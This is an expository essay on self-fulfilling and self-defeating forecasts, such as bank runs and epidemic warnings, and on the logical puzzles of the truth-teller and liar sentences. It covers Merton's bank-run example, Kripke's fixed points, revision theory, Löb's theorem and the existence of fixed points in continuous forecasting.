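# Forecasts with several self-fulfilling values and the truth-teller sentence

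## Forecasts that help cause what they forecast

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that proves accurate once people have read and acted on it. Bank runs are the usual example. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so if enough depositors ask for their money on the same day, even a sound bank cannot pay them all. Suppose a town has one bank and one newspaper, and every Friday the newspaper prints a forecast of whether the bank will suffer a run in the coming week. The depositors trust the forecast. If it is "run", they hurry to withdraw their money before the cash is gone, and the bank fails. If it is "no run", they leave their money where it is, and the bank survives.

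*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same example, with an AI system making the newspaper's forecast. A human editor would be in the same position. Suppose the editor is honest and knows everything about the bank's books and how each depositor will respond to the news. The editor can then work out that a run will follow the forecast "run" and that no run will follow the forecast "no run". But the editor can't choose between them by asking which is right, as one ordinarily would, because either forecast would be right if printed.

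### Merton's prophecy and the newspaper's

The name and the bank example both come from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells the story of the Last National Bank, a flourishing business in 1932. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices two dozen factory workers queuing in front of the tellers when they should be at work. A rumor has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queues grow longer and more anxious, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent.

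For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way, and their actions make the false idea come true. Sociologists use "definition of the situation" to mean what people take their circumstances to be. The initial falsehood matters to Merton. Millingville's bank was solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumor, yet anyone who had predicted its collapse could cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

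Merton used the bank as a parable for his real subject, prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers were strikebreakers. With few other jobs open to them, many of the excluded workers then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion had produced the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members.

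The newspaper's forecast is not quite a prophecy of this kind. Merton can call the rumor false because the bank would have carried on without it. In the town with the Friday forecast, the depositors always get one forecast or the other. Before publication, "run" is not yet wrong and "no run" is not yet right, and publishing either one would make it right. Perhaps the depositors would stay put if the newspaper printed nothing, but a printed "run" would still be accurate, so this would not make "no run" the natural truth. Merton's own account does not treat the bank's stability as independent of belief either. He writes that it had depended on the depositors' belief that people would keep their economic promises, which means their confidence had also been self-fulfilling for years before the panic.

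Later writers have relaxed the requirement that the belief be false at first. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points to cases in which it is hard to say what was true beforehand. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, for example, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable until then. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had shown restraint, and answers that the crowd would have gone home. He therefore requires only that the belief be false *or arbitrary*. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Both of the newspaper's forecasts are arbitrary in this sense.

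Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and think that the belief merely reflected the facts. He therefore does not count driving on the left in Britain as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every driver knows that the only reason to do it is that everyone else does. The newspaper's forecast can fulfil itself without meeting this condition. The depositors may understand that the forecast is emptying the bank, but each would still rather withdraw their money than wait while others withdraw theirs.

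King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, don't require a self-fulfilling prediction to start out false. They require only that its outcome come about because of how people used the prediction. They describe a teacher who hears that a student will succeed and sets harder exercises, and the student rises to them. Without the prediction, the student would have found some other motivation, so nothing false became true, but the prediction still helped cause the success. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, instead counts a theory as self-fulfilling only if an earlier prediction from it was false and a later one came true because people believed it and reacted. Harel's practical reason is that scientists can check a series of predictions against data but can never observe what would have happened otherwise. This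 is a sensible requirement for an empirical test, but it fits the town badly, because both forecasts would have been accurate from the first Friday on.

### The reaction map and its fixed points

A little notation makes the comparison between such cases easier. Let 1 stand for "yes, there will be a run" and 0 for "no, there will not", and let the same numbers stand for what then happens. The *reaction map* is the function f that takes a published forecast p to the probability f(p) that the event then has. As long as everything is a plain yes or no, f(p) is itself either 1 or 0. (Forecasts in between, such as a 60 percent chance of a run, bring complications of their own.)

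A *fixed point* of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged. A forecast p is *self-fulfilling* if it is a fixed point of its reaction map f, so that f(p) = p. A forecast is *self-defeating* if publishing it makes it inaccurate. In the town, f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so both forecasts are self-fulfilling.

Two possible forecasts, each with two possible outcomes, allow exactly four reaction maps.

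| After the forecast "yes" | After the forecast "no" | Fixed points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | It does not happen | Two, "yes" and "no" | A run on the town's bank |
| It does not happen | It happens | None | An epidemic that a warning would avert |
| It happens | It happens | One, "yes" | Halley's comet, in a year when it is due |
| It does not happen | It does not happen | One, "no" | Halley's comet, in any other year |

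The epidemic example comes from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). If the forecast is for many Covid-19 cases, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few. If the forecast is for few cases, policymakers do nothing and there are many. Neither forecast can be right, which is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. The example is deliberately simple. If distancing were half-hearted, there might be many cases after either forecast, and "many" would then be a fixed point.

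Harel quotes an older example from a 1963 article by Buck, in which an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never happens. If the economist had predicted no glut, they would presumably have planted as before and produced one. Merton called such forecasts suicidal prophecies but discussed them only in a footnote.

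Others thought self-defeating forecasts were the more serious problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recall that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economic activity it was about. Traffic predictions can fail in a similar way when drivers all switch to the route that is supposed to be clear. Morgenstern feared that no published forecast could be right, whereas the town's editor can choose among several forecasts that would each come true if published.

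The comet is in the table because it shows how wide the definition is. The comet returns whatever anyone publishes, so "it will return" is a fixed point and counts as self-fulfilling, although the forecast causes nothing. It would not count in ordinary speech or by King and Mertens's definition. The wide definition, which Oesterheld and colleagues share, is convenient for asking which forecasts would be accurate after publication, whatever the reason. The forecast "it will not return" is false but not self-defeating, because publishing it did not make it false. Boeken and colleagues describe a self-defeating prophecy as one that causes its own error, but their formula is less strict and covers any forecast that differs from the outcome.

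A reaction map also does not show how an outcome comes about. King and Mertens's student succeeds with the prediction and would have succeeded without it, so the student belongs in the same row of the table as the comet, even though the prediction influenced the student's work.

Where there are two fixed points, the forecast does affect the outcome. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy in effect requires two of them. In his example, a teacher believes that a student is very able, teaches accordingly, and gets an able student; had the teacher believed the student mediocre, the student would have done poorly. King and Mertens describe a similar experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. They gave teachers at a school the names of about a fifth of the children and said that a test had identified them as likely to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight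 months later, these children had gained significantly more in IQ than the rest. The names had actually been chosen at random, so the forecast was as close to arbitrary as an experimenter can make it. The experiment covered only half of the reaction map, though, since nobody told the teachers that any child would do badly.

A credit score may help cause the default or repayment it predicts. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. For a borderline borrower, a forecast of default and a forecast of repayment could each come true if lenders believed it.

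### The liar and the truth-teller

Logicians have long known two sentences that behave much like the epidemic and the bank. One is the *liar*, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes them, so it is not true. If it is false, then it is not true, which is what it states, so it is true. Each assumption leads to its own denial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains, and the result is a paradox.

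The other is the *truth-teller*, "This sentence is true." If we suppose that it is true, then things are as it describes them, so there is no contradiction. If we suppose that it is false, then things are not as it describes them, so again there is no contradiction. Both answers are consistent, and it is hard to think of a fact that would decide between them. *Self-Reference and Paradox* therefore does not count it as a paradox. *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) makes the same distinction between the two sentences but classes both as ungrounded, which means roughly that their truth values are not settled by any facts other than facts about truth.

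If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", assuming either value for the liar sentence leads to the other value, as in the epidemic example, while assuming either value for the truth-teller leads to the same value, as in the bank example.

### Degrees of belief and the marking of forecasts

Most forecasters work with probabilities. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80 percent confident that something is the case and so has a credence of 0.8 in it.

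A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that honest reporting is optimal when the forecast cannot affect the event. The Brier score, for instance, penalizes a forecast by the square of its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain has an expected penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8, which is the lowest possible, and 0.20 for reporting 1.

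Boeken and colleagues find the proviso about not affecting the event in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence what happened. Forecasting rain meets that condition, but forecasting a bank run does not. The editor's credence in a run depends on which forecast the editor decides to print, so "report what you believe" is no longer a clear instruction.

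This raises two questions. The first is whether the facts leave the newspaper's forecast open in the same way as they leave open the truth value of "This sentence is true", or whether the two cases are alike only in having two fixed points. The second is what it means for a predictor to pick one of several self-fulfilling forecasts, when the choice determines whether the town will have a bank the following week.

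## The truth-teller sentence and why nothing settles its truth value

"Snow is white" is true because of the color of snow. The logician Alfred Tarski built on this idea with the *T-schema*, by which a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. Every sentence has its own instance of the schema, such as ""Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white." An instance normally helps because it replaces a question about a sentence with a question about something else, so you can find out whether "Snow is white" is true by looking at snow.

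No fact outside the truth-teller settles whether it is true. The truth-teller, D, is the sentence "D is true". Its instance of the schema is "'D is true' is true if and only if D is true". Since the sentence in the inner quotation marks is D itself, this shortens to "D is true if and only if D is true". Every statement of the form "p if and only if p" holds, so the schema allows D to be either true or false. The liar, C, is the sentence "C is not true". Its instance shortens to "C is true if and only if C is not true", which neither truth value satisfies.

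The shortened instance of the T-schema for D is a logical truth. Philosophers who restrict the schema because of the liar still have to accept this instance, so restricting the schema does not give the truth-teller a truth value. Only a fuller account of how sentences come to be true could do that, and logicians have developed two well-known ones.

### Kripke's construction on four sentences

Tarski's theory rules out both the liar and the truth-teller. It divides language into levels, and the word "true" at each level applies only to sentences from lower levels, so no sentence can be about its own truth. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people do not talk this way. In his example, which Jiang recounts in *Truth and Dependence* (2025), Dean says that nothing Nixon says about Watergate is true, and Nixon says the same about what Dean says. Each man's "true" would have to be on a higher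 level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet we understand both remarks, and we can tell that Dean's is false if Nixon has said one true thing about Watergate.

Kripke (1975) also pointed out that ordinary facts can make a sentence refer to itself. "The only sentence on the blackboard in Room 3 is true" is harmless until somebody writes it on the empty blackboard in Room 3, which makes it a truth-teller. No rule of grammar could therefore exclude such sentences in advance.

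Kripke therefore kept a single word "true" and let some sentences go without a truth value. He asks us to imagine explaining the word to someone who does not know it yet. We tell this learner to call a sentence true whenever they are entitled to assert the sentence itself, and false whenever they are entitled to deny it. Suppose the learner's language has only four sentences:

- A: Snow is white.
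- B: A is true.
- C: C is not true. (the liar)
- D: D is true. (the truth-teller)

The learner starts with no truth values and applies three rules repeatedly. A sentence about snow gets its value from the facts about snow. A sentence of the form "X is true" gets the value X already has, if any. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its value if it has one, and otherwise leaves it without a value.

| Sentence | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
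|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white | none | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | none | none | true | true |
| C: C is not true | none | none | none | none |
| D: D is true | none | none | none | none |

At step 1 the learner looks at snow and calls A true. At step 2 A has a value, so B gets one too. Nothing changes at step 3 or any later step. The truth-teller never gets a value, because the learner could give it one only if it already had one. The liar never gets a value for the same reason. The learner can't call "C is not true" true on the ground that C has no value, because under the third rule "not" can only reverse a value that is already there.

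In a richer language the learner may need infinitely many steps, and then more steps after those. But no step takes a value away, so eventually there are no more values to add. Kripke called the result the *least fixed point*. It is a fixed point because applying the rules to it returns the same assignment, and it is the least because every other fixed point contains all of its values.

A fixed point of a reaction map is a single value, the self-fulfilling forecast. Kripke's fixed point covers a whole language, giving each sentence, including the truth-teller, a truth value or leaving a gap.

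### Grounded, paradoxical and intrinsic sentences

The truth-teller, D, differs from the liar, C, when the learner starts with an opinion about it. If the learner starts with D true, applying the rules gives A and B their usual values and leaves D true, so the result is also a fixed point. Starting with D false works equally well. Starting with a value for C doesn't give a fixed point, because that value would change at the next step. The four-sentence language therefore has exactly three fixed points. A and B are true in all of them, and C has no value in any. D is true in one, false in another and without a value in the least fixed point.

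*Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* defines a sentence as *grounded* if it is true in all of these fixed points or false in all of them, and as *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any of them. So A and B are grounded, the liar is paradoxical, and the truth-teller is neither. Kripke noted that we could consistently use the word "true" in a way that gave the truth-teller a truth value, though we don't have to, but that we could not do this for the liar.

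A language can contain any number of truth-tellers whose values don't constrain one another. For every way of assigning true, false or neither to each of them, there is a fixed point that gives them those values, so ten truth-tellers allow 59,049 combinations.

Some ungrounded sentences are less arbitrary than the truth-teller. "This sentence is true or it is not true" has no value in the least fixed point, because the learner would need to know whether it is true before evaluating either half. But it is true in some fixed points and false in none, so a learner who decided to call it true would never contradict another learner about it. Kripke calls such a sentence *intrinsic*. A fixed point is intrinsic if its truths are consistent with the truths of every other fixed point, and a sentence is intrinsic if it has a truth value in some intrinsic fixed point. The truth-teller is not intrinsic,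 because any fixed point that gives it a truth value conflicts with one that gives it the opposite value.

"D is true or D is not true" is also true in some fixed points and false in none, but it isn't intrinsic, because it becomes true only once somebody has picked a value for D, and a different learner may have picked the other value. Apart from a few scattered examples, logicians long had little idea which ungrounded sentences are intrinsic. Hsiung and Yuan (2025), in *Kripke's Intrinsic Truths in Boolean Systems*, set out to find a general criterion.

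Changing the rules for gaps does not give the truth-teller a truth value either. Under one alternative rule, the learner considers every way of filling the gaps with "true" and "not true", and calls a sentence true if it is true under all of them. "This sentence is true or it is not true" then becomes true at the first step. The truth-teller remains a gap because it is true under some fillings and false under others.

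One could hold that the truth-teller is neither true nor false. Kripke's construction permits this but doesn't require it, since there are also fixed points where D is true and others where D is false, and they satisfy the same rules. Someone who prefers the least fixed point, where D has neither value, needs a further reason, such as a policy of never assigning a value without grounds.

### Revising a first guess

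In the *revision theory of truth*, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a 1993 book, the learner starts by guessing whether each sentence is true or not true. The learner then uses the T-schema to work out which sentences should be true if this hypothesis were right. The result is a second hypothesis, which the learner revises in the same way, and so on without end. Gupta and Belnap then track each sentence's value over the whole sequence.

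Suppose the learner of the four-sentence language first guesses that nothing is true. After one revision, A is true because snow is white, and C is true because the learner guessed that it was not. After the second revision, B is also true and C is not. From then on, A and B stay true and C changes at every step. D is never true, because it was not true in the original guess. If the learner had instead guessed that everything is true, A and B would still have ended up true and C would still have kept changing, but D would have stayed true.

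Unlike the liar's truth value, the truth-teller's stops changing at once, but it stays at whatever the learner first guessed. Continuing the revisions past every finite step doesn't change it, because a sentence whose value has stopped changing keeps that value.

Circularity alone does not have this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* discusses an example with three sentences, which we can write as follows:

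- E: F is true or G is true.
- F: E is true.
- G: E is not true.

These sentences are only about one another, not about anything like snow, but the learner still reaches a definite answer. If the learner first guesses that E is true, F is true after one revision, and if the learner first guesses that E is not true, G is true after one revision. In both cases E is true after two revisions, and from the third revision on, E and F are true and G is not.

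Jiang objects that the theory gives too much weight to where revising leads. Take a sentence P, "P and Q are both true or both untrue", and a sentence Q, "P is true". Of the four combinations of truth values, only the one with both sentences true is consistent. A learner who starts there stays there, but one who starts with any of the other three cycles through those three forever. Jiang compares this with Newton's method for solving equations, which can miss a solution if the first guess is poor. On Jiang's view, what matters is whether there is exactly one consistent assignment, however hard it may be to reach by correcting mistakes.

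### Counting fixed points

Jiang's own theory represents each sentence as a function that takes a supposed truth value and returns the value the sentence would then have by the T-schema. If the sentence depends on other sentences, the function also takes a supposed value for each of them. This function is the reaction map with a supposed truth value in place of a published forecast. The liar's function has no fixed point, like the epidemic's reaction map, and the truth-teller's has two, like the bank's reaction map. Jiang calls a sentence with no fixed point paradoxical and one with several *hypodoxical*.

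The theory draws on logic puzzles about villages where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In Jiang's example, one of two villagers says that exactly one of them is a knight, and the other says that they are both knights or both knaves. This is possible only if the first is a knight and the second a knave. A good puzzle has exactly one solution. We would complain that a puzzle with no solution is inconsistent, and that one with several gives too little information.

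A villager's statement "I am a knight" is uninformative, because a knight and a knave would both say it. But the puzzle's author could add a clue, since the villager is already one or the other and a neighbor may know which. For the truth-teller, it is hard to see what fact a clue could supply. As Jiang remarks, the sentence is only about itself, so we should not need extra information to decide whether it is true.

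The three approaches sort the sentences as follows.

| Sentence | Output if supposed true | Output if supposed false | Fixed points of its function | Status in Kripke's theory | Under revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | true | 1 | Grounded | Becomes true |
| This sentence is true or it is not true | true | true | 1 | Ungrounded but intrinsic | Becomes true |
| The truth-teller | true | false | 2 | Ungrounded, neither paradoxical nor intrinsic | Keeps the value first guessed |
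| The liar | false | true | 0 | Paradoxical | Flips for ever |

They disagree about some sentences. Jiang, who attaches no importance to groundedness, counts "This sentence is true or it is not true" as true. But they all leave the truth-teller with more than one acceptable value.

Adding a second sentence that refers to the truth-teller D doesn't settle D's truth value, because different sentences force different values. Let M be "D is true or M is not true". If D is false, M becomes a liar sentence, so the only consistent assignment makes D and M both true. Now let N be "D is true and N is not true". If D is true, N becomes a liar sentence, so the only consistent assignment makes D and N both false. Jiang gives two sentences equivalent to these. For this reason, Jiang's theory counts a sentence as true or false only if every sentence it depends on also has exactly one fixed point, a condition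 that neither M nor N can meet.

D and M can be given consistent truth values in one language, and so can D and N, but D, M and N together cannot. Jiang concludes that the truth-teller is paradoxical in a weak sense.

### Hypodoxes, and whether they are paradoxes

The philosopher Peter Eldridge-Smith coined the word "hypodox" for a case where the principles we accept allow more than one answer but don't determine which is correct, whereas in a paradox they lead to incompatible answers. In *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox*, Eldridge-Smith (2024) counts the 21st birthday of someone born on 29 February as a hypodox. It could fall on 28 February or 1 March, and the ordinary idea of a birthday doesn't determine which. He has also found hypodoxes in stories about time travel.

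Parliament could settle the birthday by passing a law. Adding a principle like this can always resolve a hypodox, but it can't remove a contradiction. Resolving a paradox requires giving something up, and Eldridge-Smith's paper is about cases where doing so turns the paradox into a hypodox. One case is a formal system in which the liar sentence itself is merely underdetermined.

We could adopt a rule for the truth-teller too, declaring all such sentences false, but a rule declaring them all true would be just as consistent. Philosophers have defended each possible verdict (true, false and neither), but none has become the accepted answer.

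Most logicians regard hypodoxes as odd but harmless. Those who disagree usually add a principle that turns the oddity into a contradiction. Suppose Dean's only remark about Watergate amounts to "What Nixon says is not true", and Nixon's only remark about it amounts to "What Dean says is not true". Consistency requires one remark to be true and the other not. But nothing distinguishes them, so if like cases must have like truth values, we have a contradiction. Jiang replies that the equations x = −y and y = −x are also symmetrical, yet x = 3 and y = −3 solve them. The symmetry only means that x = −3 and y = 3 solve them too.

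According to a different principle, two situations can differ in which sentences are true only if they also differ in some other way. The truth-teller seems to violate this principle, since we can describe two situations that match in every other respect, with the truth-teller true in one and false in the other. This is perhaps the clearest way to state what is troubling about the sentence. But the principle is much less obvious than the T-schema, so giving it up is not absurd.

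Billon (2018), in *Paradoxical hypodoxes*, argues that the truth-teller leads to a contradiction without either principle. The argument starts from the definition that introduces the sentence: let D be the sentence "D is true". A successful definition picks out exactly one thing, in this case an interpreted sentence, which Billon treats as a pair consisting of a string of words and a truth value. The definition specifies the string, but "D is true" has by definition whatever value D has, so the value of D is defined as the value of D. If the definition succeeds, exactly one value must fit this condition, but true and false both fit.

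The liar conflicts with the other half of the same requirement, that a definition should pick out at least one thing, because no truth value fits the liar's condition. Billon argues that if we trust definitions in general, "at most one" is as plausible as "at least one", so the truth-teller and the liar are about equally paradoxical. A solution to the liar does not automatically solve the truth-teller. If we add a third truth value that "not" leaves unchanged, the liar can have that value and its function gains a fixed point, but the truth-teller's function goes from two fixed points to three.

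Many circular definitions, such as "Let c be the number that equals c", fail without causing a paradox. According to Billon, the truth-teller is different because "D is true" is a grammatical sentence that we seem to understand, whereas we had no reason to expect the definition of c to work.

The best reply comes from the revision theory, and Billon concedes that it blocks the argument. Gupta and Belnap restrict substitution in circular definitions by numbering the steps, so that the value of D at one step is the value D had at the step before. This rule takes us from one hypothesis to the next, but it doesn't guarantee that any value can stay the same from step to step, or that only one can. We can then no longer always replace a defined term with its definition, a rule we rely on everywhere else, but this is a small drawback because the restriction makes a difference only when a definition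 is circular.

Billon's argument also needs a stronger premise than the liar paradox does. The liar leads to a contradiction if we assume only that "S is true" has the same value as S. For the truth-teller, Billon must assume that the value of "S is true" is *by definition* the value of S, and admits that this leaves room for quibbling. On balance, the truth-teller seems less paradoxical than the liar. Billon's argument still shows that a sentence can be well formed without having exactly one truth value.

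### A sentence about its own provability

The truth-teller supports itself, in the sense that if we suppose it is true, then it is true. A closely related sentence shows that this self-support is not what makes the truth-teller's truth value arbitrary.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence of arithmetic, H, that amounts to "This sentence is provable". Sentences of arithmetic can refer to sentences because logicians assign each sentence a code number, and "provable" means provable from a fixed set of axioms. If H is provable, it is true. If H is not provable, it is false, and a false sentence ought not to be provable. Each supposition seems consistent, as with the truth-teller.

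Martin Löb found that H is provable. His argument uses a helper sentence K, "If K is provable, then H".

1. Suppose that K is provable. The axioms then prove that if K is provable, H holds. They also prove that K is provable, because checking a proof is a matter of routine arithmetic. Together these give a proof of H.
2. So if K is provable, H is provable.
3. H is equivalent to "H is provable". So if K is provable, then H.
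4. But that is K itself. Steps 1 to 3 can all be carried out from the axioms, so we have now proved K.
5. Since K is provable, step 1 gives a proof of H.

Löb's theorem is the more general result that whenever the axioms prove "If S is provable, then S", they also prove S. We cannot replace "provable" with "true". "If 'Grass can fly' is true, then grass can fly" obviously follows from the T-schema, but as Jiang points out, nobody would conclude from it that grass can fly. The theorem doesn't lead to such conclusions about provability because the axioms do not usually prove "If S is provable, then S".

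The two suppositions about H were therefore never equally good. A proof of H is a finite list of formulas, and such a list either exists or doesn't, regardless of what we suppose. No such independent fact determines whether the truth-teller is true.

The result depends on how one writes "provable" as a formula. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach 2021) describes a trick that Georg Kreisel used in 1953, before Löb's answer. Kreisel replaced "is provable" with "is this very sentence or is provable". The sentence that applies this phrase to itself is trivially provable, so the phrase still applies only to provable sentences. He also used "is provable and is not this very sentence". The sentence that applies this phrase to itself is refutable, so the phrase still applies to every provable sentence. Both phrases apply to exactly the provable sentences, yet they give opposite answers to Henkin's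 question. The standard formula for provability removes this ambiguity, because all sentences equivalent to their own provability are then equivalent to each other.

Arithmetic also has truth-tellers. No formula of arithmetic can express truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but some formulas express it for sentences up to a given complexity. The simplest case is Σ₁ sentences, which state that some number has a property that can be checked by calculation. Halbach reports that the natural Σ₁ truth-teller is refutable, provided that the code number of an expression is always larger than those of its parts. Roughly, any number that showed the sentence to be true would have to contain a smaller number that also showed it, and this descent can't go on forever. For sentences stating that every number has some checkable property, the natural truth-teller is provable.

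Vann McGee noticed that truth for Σ₁ sentences can also be expressed as provability from a certain weaker set of axioms. The truth-teller that uses this formula is provable, by Löb's theorem. The axioms of arithmetic prove the T-schema for both formulas, for every Σ₁ sentence, yet one truth-teller is provable and the other refutable. Their values depend on the particular formula inside each sentence and the facts about numbers that go with it. The English word "true" comes with no such formula or facts, so only the T-schema is available to settle the value of "This sentence is true."

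## Forecasts with several self-fulfilling values

The town's newspaper could give the chance of a bank run as a percentage, as weather forecasters usually do for rain, instead of predicting just "run" or "no run". The reaction map f is then defined for every p from 0 to 1, and a forecast p is still self-fulfilling if f(p) = p.

One week's events cannot show whether such a forecast was right. If the newspaper prints "60 percent" and the bank survives, the forecast was still right if the chance of a run, once the depositors had read it, was 60 percent. Over many cases, a forecaster can be tested for *calibration*, which Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats as the minimum that a valid probability forecast must meet. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happened on 60 percent of the occasions when the forecast was 60 percent, and likewise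 for every other figure. If depositors in a hundred such towns read "60 percent", about sixty of the towns should have a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting p and f(p) to match. If they could differ by any amount, a reader who saw "60 percent" would learn nothing about how much danger the bank was in.

### Morgenstern's chase and the replies of 1954

In his 1928 book, Morgenstern denied that a public economic forecast could pass this kind of test. He illustrated the problem, as Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, in which case Holmes should stay on until Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy,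 because far more than two people are guessing about each other.

The chase illustrates a self-defeating forecast, since Holmes wants to be somewhere other than where the forecast puts him. Depositors, by contrast, tend to do what the forecast leads them to expect of each other. Morgenstern's general claim also has a gap. When people react to a forecast, the outcome differs from what it would have been without the forecast, but not necessarily from the forecast itself.

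Two papers used this gap in 1954. The economist Herbert Simon, who had come across the problem in Hayek's work, wrote one about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, about prices. They distinguished a *private* prediction, which affects nothing because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a *public* one, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

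Suppose the forecast is now candidate A's share of the vote in an election, though any quantity between 0 and 1 works in the same way. A would get 55 percent if nobody published a poll, but some voters side with the underdog, so A loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50. If the pollster publishes 55, A gets 54. If the pollster publishes 54, A gets 54.2. If the pollster publishes x, A gets 55 − 0.2(x − 50), which equals x when x is about 54.17, so that is the accurate figure to publish. If the voters instead side with the leader and A gains a fifth of a point for every point above 50, the accurate figure is 56.25. In both cases the accurate public forecast differs from the accurate private forecast of 55.

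The argument does not require repeated corrections to settle down, as they do in going from 55 to 54 to 54.2. The philosopher Roger Buck read the 1954 result as if it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood their theorem. Suppose, for example, that an epidemic warning works so well that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.9 then leads to a chance of 0.1, and a forecast of 0.1 leads to a chance of 0.9, so a forecaster who keeps correcting will alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 0.5 would still be accurate, and the forecaster can find it by solving p = 1 − p, without first publishing any wrong forecasts.

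This also weakens the prophet's dilemma somewhat. When the epidemic forecaster could only say "yes" or "no", neither forecast was accurate. Now the forecaster can accurately say that the chance is even, although that may be disappointing to hear from an expert.

### Why a continuous map must have a fixed point

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani all relied on a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single number between 0 and 1, the theorem reduces to a fact about curves in a square. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting chance, each running from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-fulfilling exactly where the curve of f meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because there the resulting chance equals the forecast.

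The curve starts on the left edge of the square, either in the bottom corner, which makes 0 a fixed point, or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, either in the top corner, which makes 1 a fixed point, or below the diagonal. A curve that goes from above the diagonal to below it has to cross it if you draw it without lifting your pencil. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe much the same drawing and point out that in one dimension this is the intermediate value theorem from a first calculus course. Brouwer's theorem extends it to forecasts with many possible outcomes.

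The function f must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast makes only a tiny change in the chance. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. Strictly speaking, he was right about elections, since a thousand voters can produce only a thousand and one different totals for a candidate. But if no two voters change their minds at the same published figure, the vote moves one voter at a time, and some forecast is accurate to within one vote, which is accurate enough for a pollster.

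The objection matters more when many people react at the same figure. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is at least 50 percent, and the actual chance is 10 percent with distancing and 90 percent without it. The curve then jumps across the diagonal, so no forecast is self-fulfilling.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster who randomizes can still achieve a kind of calibration here. If the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between publishing 49.9 and 50 percent, the outbreak happens about half the time overall, as forecast. However, outbreaks follow 90 percent of the 49.9 percent forecasts and 10 percent of the 50 percent forecasts. Perdomo's guarantee therefore applies relative to a collection of tests fixed beforehand. It does not require continuity, and Perdomo gives an efficient way to find such forecasts from data, but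 it is weaker than a guarantee that the published figure is right.

Other difficulties arise even without a rule that switches at 50 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

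A forecaster must also know the curve to find where it crosses the diagonal. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much a forecaster would have to know in Grunberg and Modigliani's model. Producers there plan according to the price they expect, which depends on the announced price and on how far they believe it. If only half the underdog voters in the election above believed the poll, the accurate figure would be about 54.55 instead of 54.17. An accurate forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster being able to find it.

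### When there is only one

The curve must meet the diagonal at least once, but under the assumptions so far it can do so more than once. Continuity therefore guarantees that a self-fulfilling forecast exists, which answers Morgenstern's objection, but if there are several, it doesn't determine which one the newspaper's editor should print.

If the slope of the curve is less than 1 everywhere, there cannot be two fixed points. With fixed points at both 0.2 and 0.7, for example, f would rise by 0.5 between them while p rose by 0.5, so its average slope there would be 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem by Stefan Banach, which requires the absolute value of the slope to stay below 1 by at least some fixed margin. Under this condition there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction leads to it from any starting forecast because every correction shrinks the remaining error.

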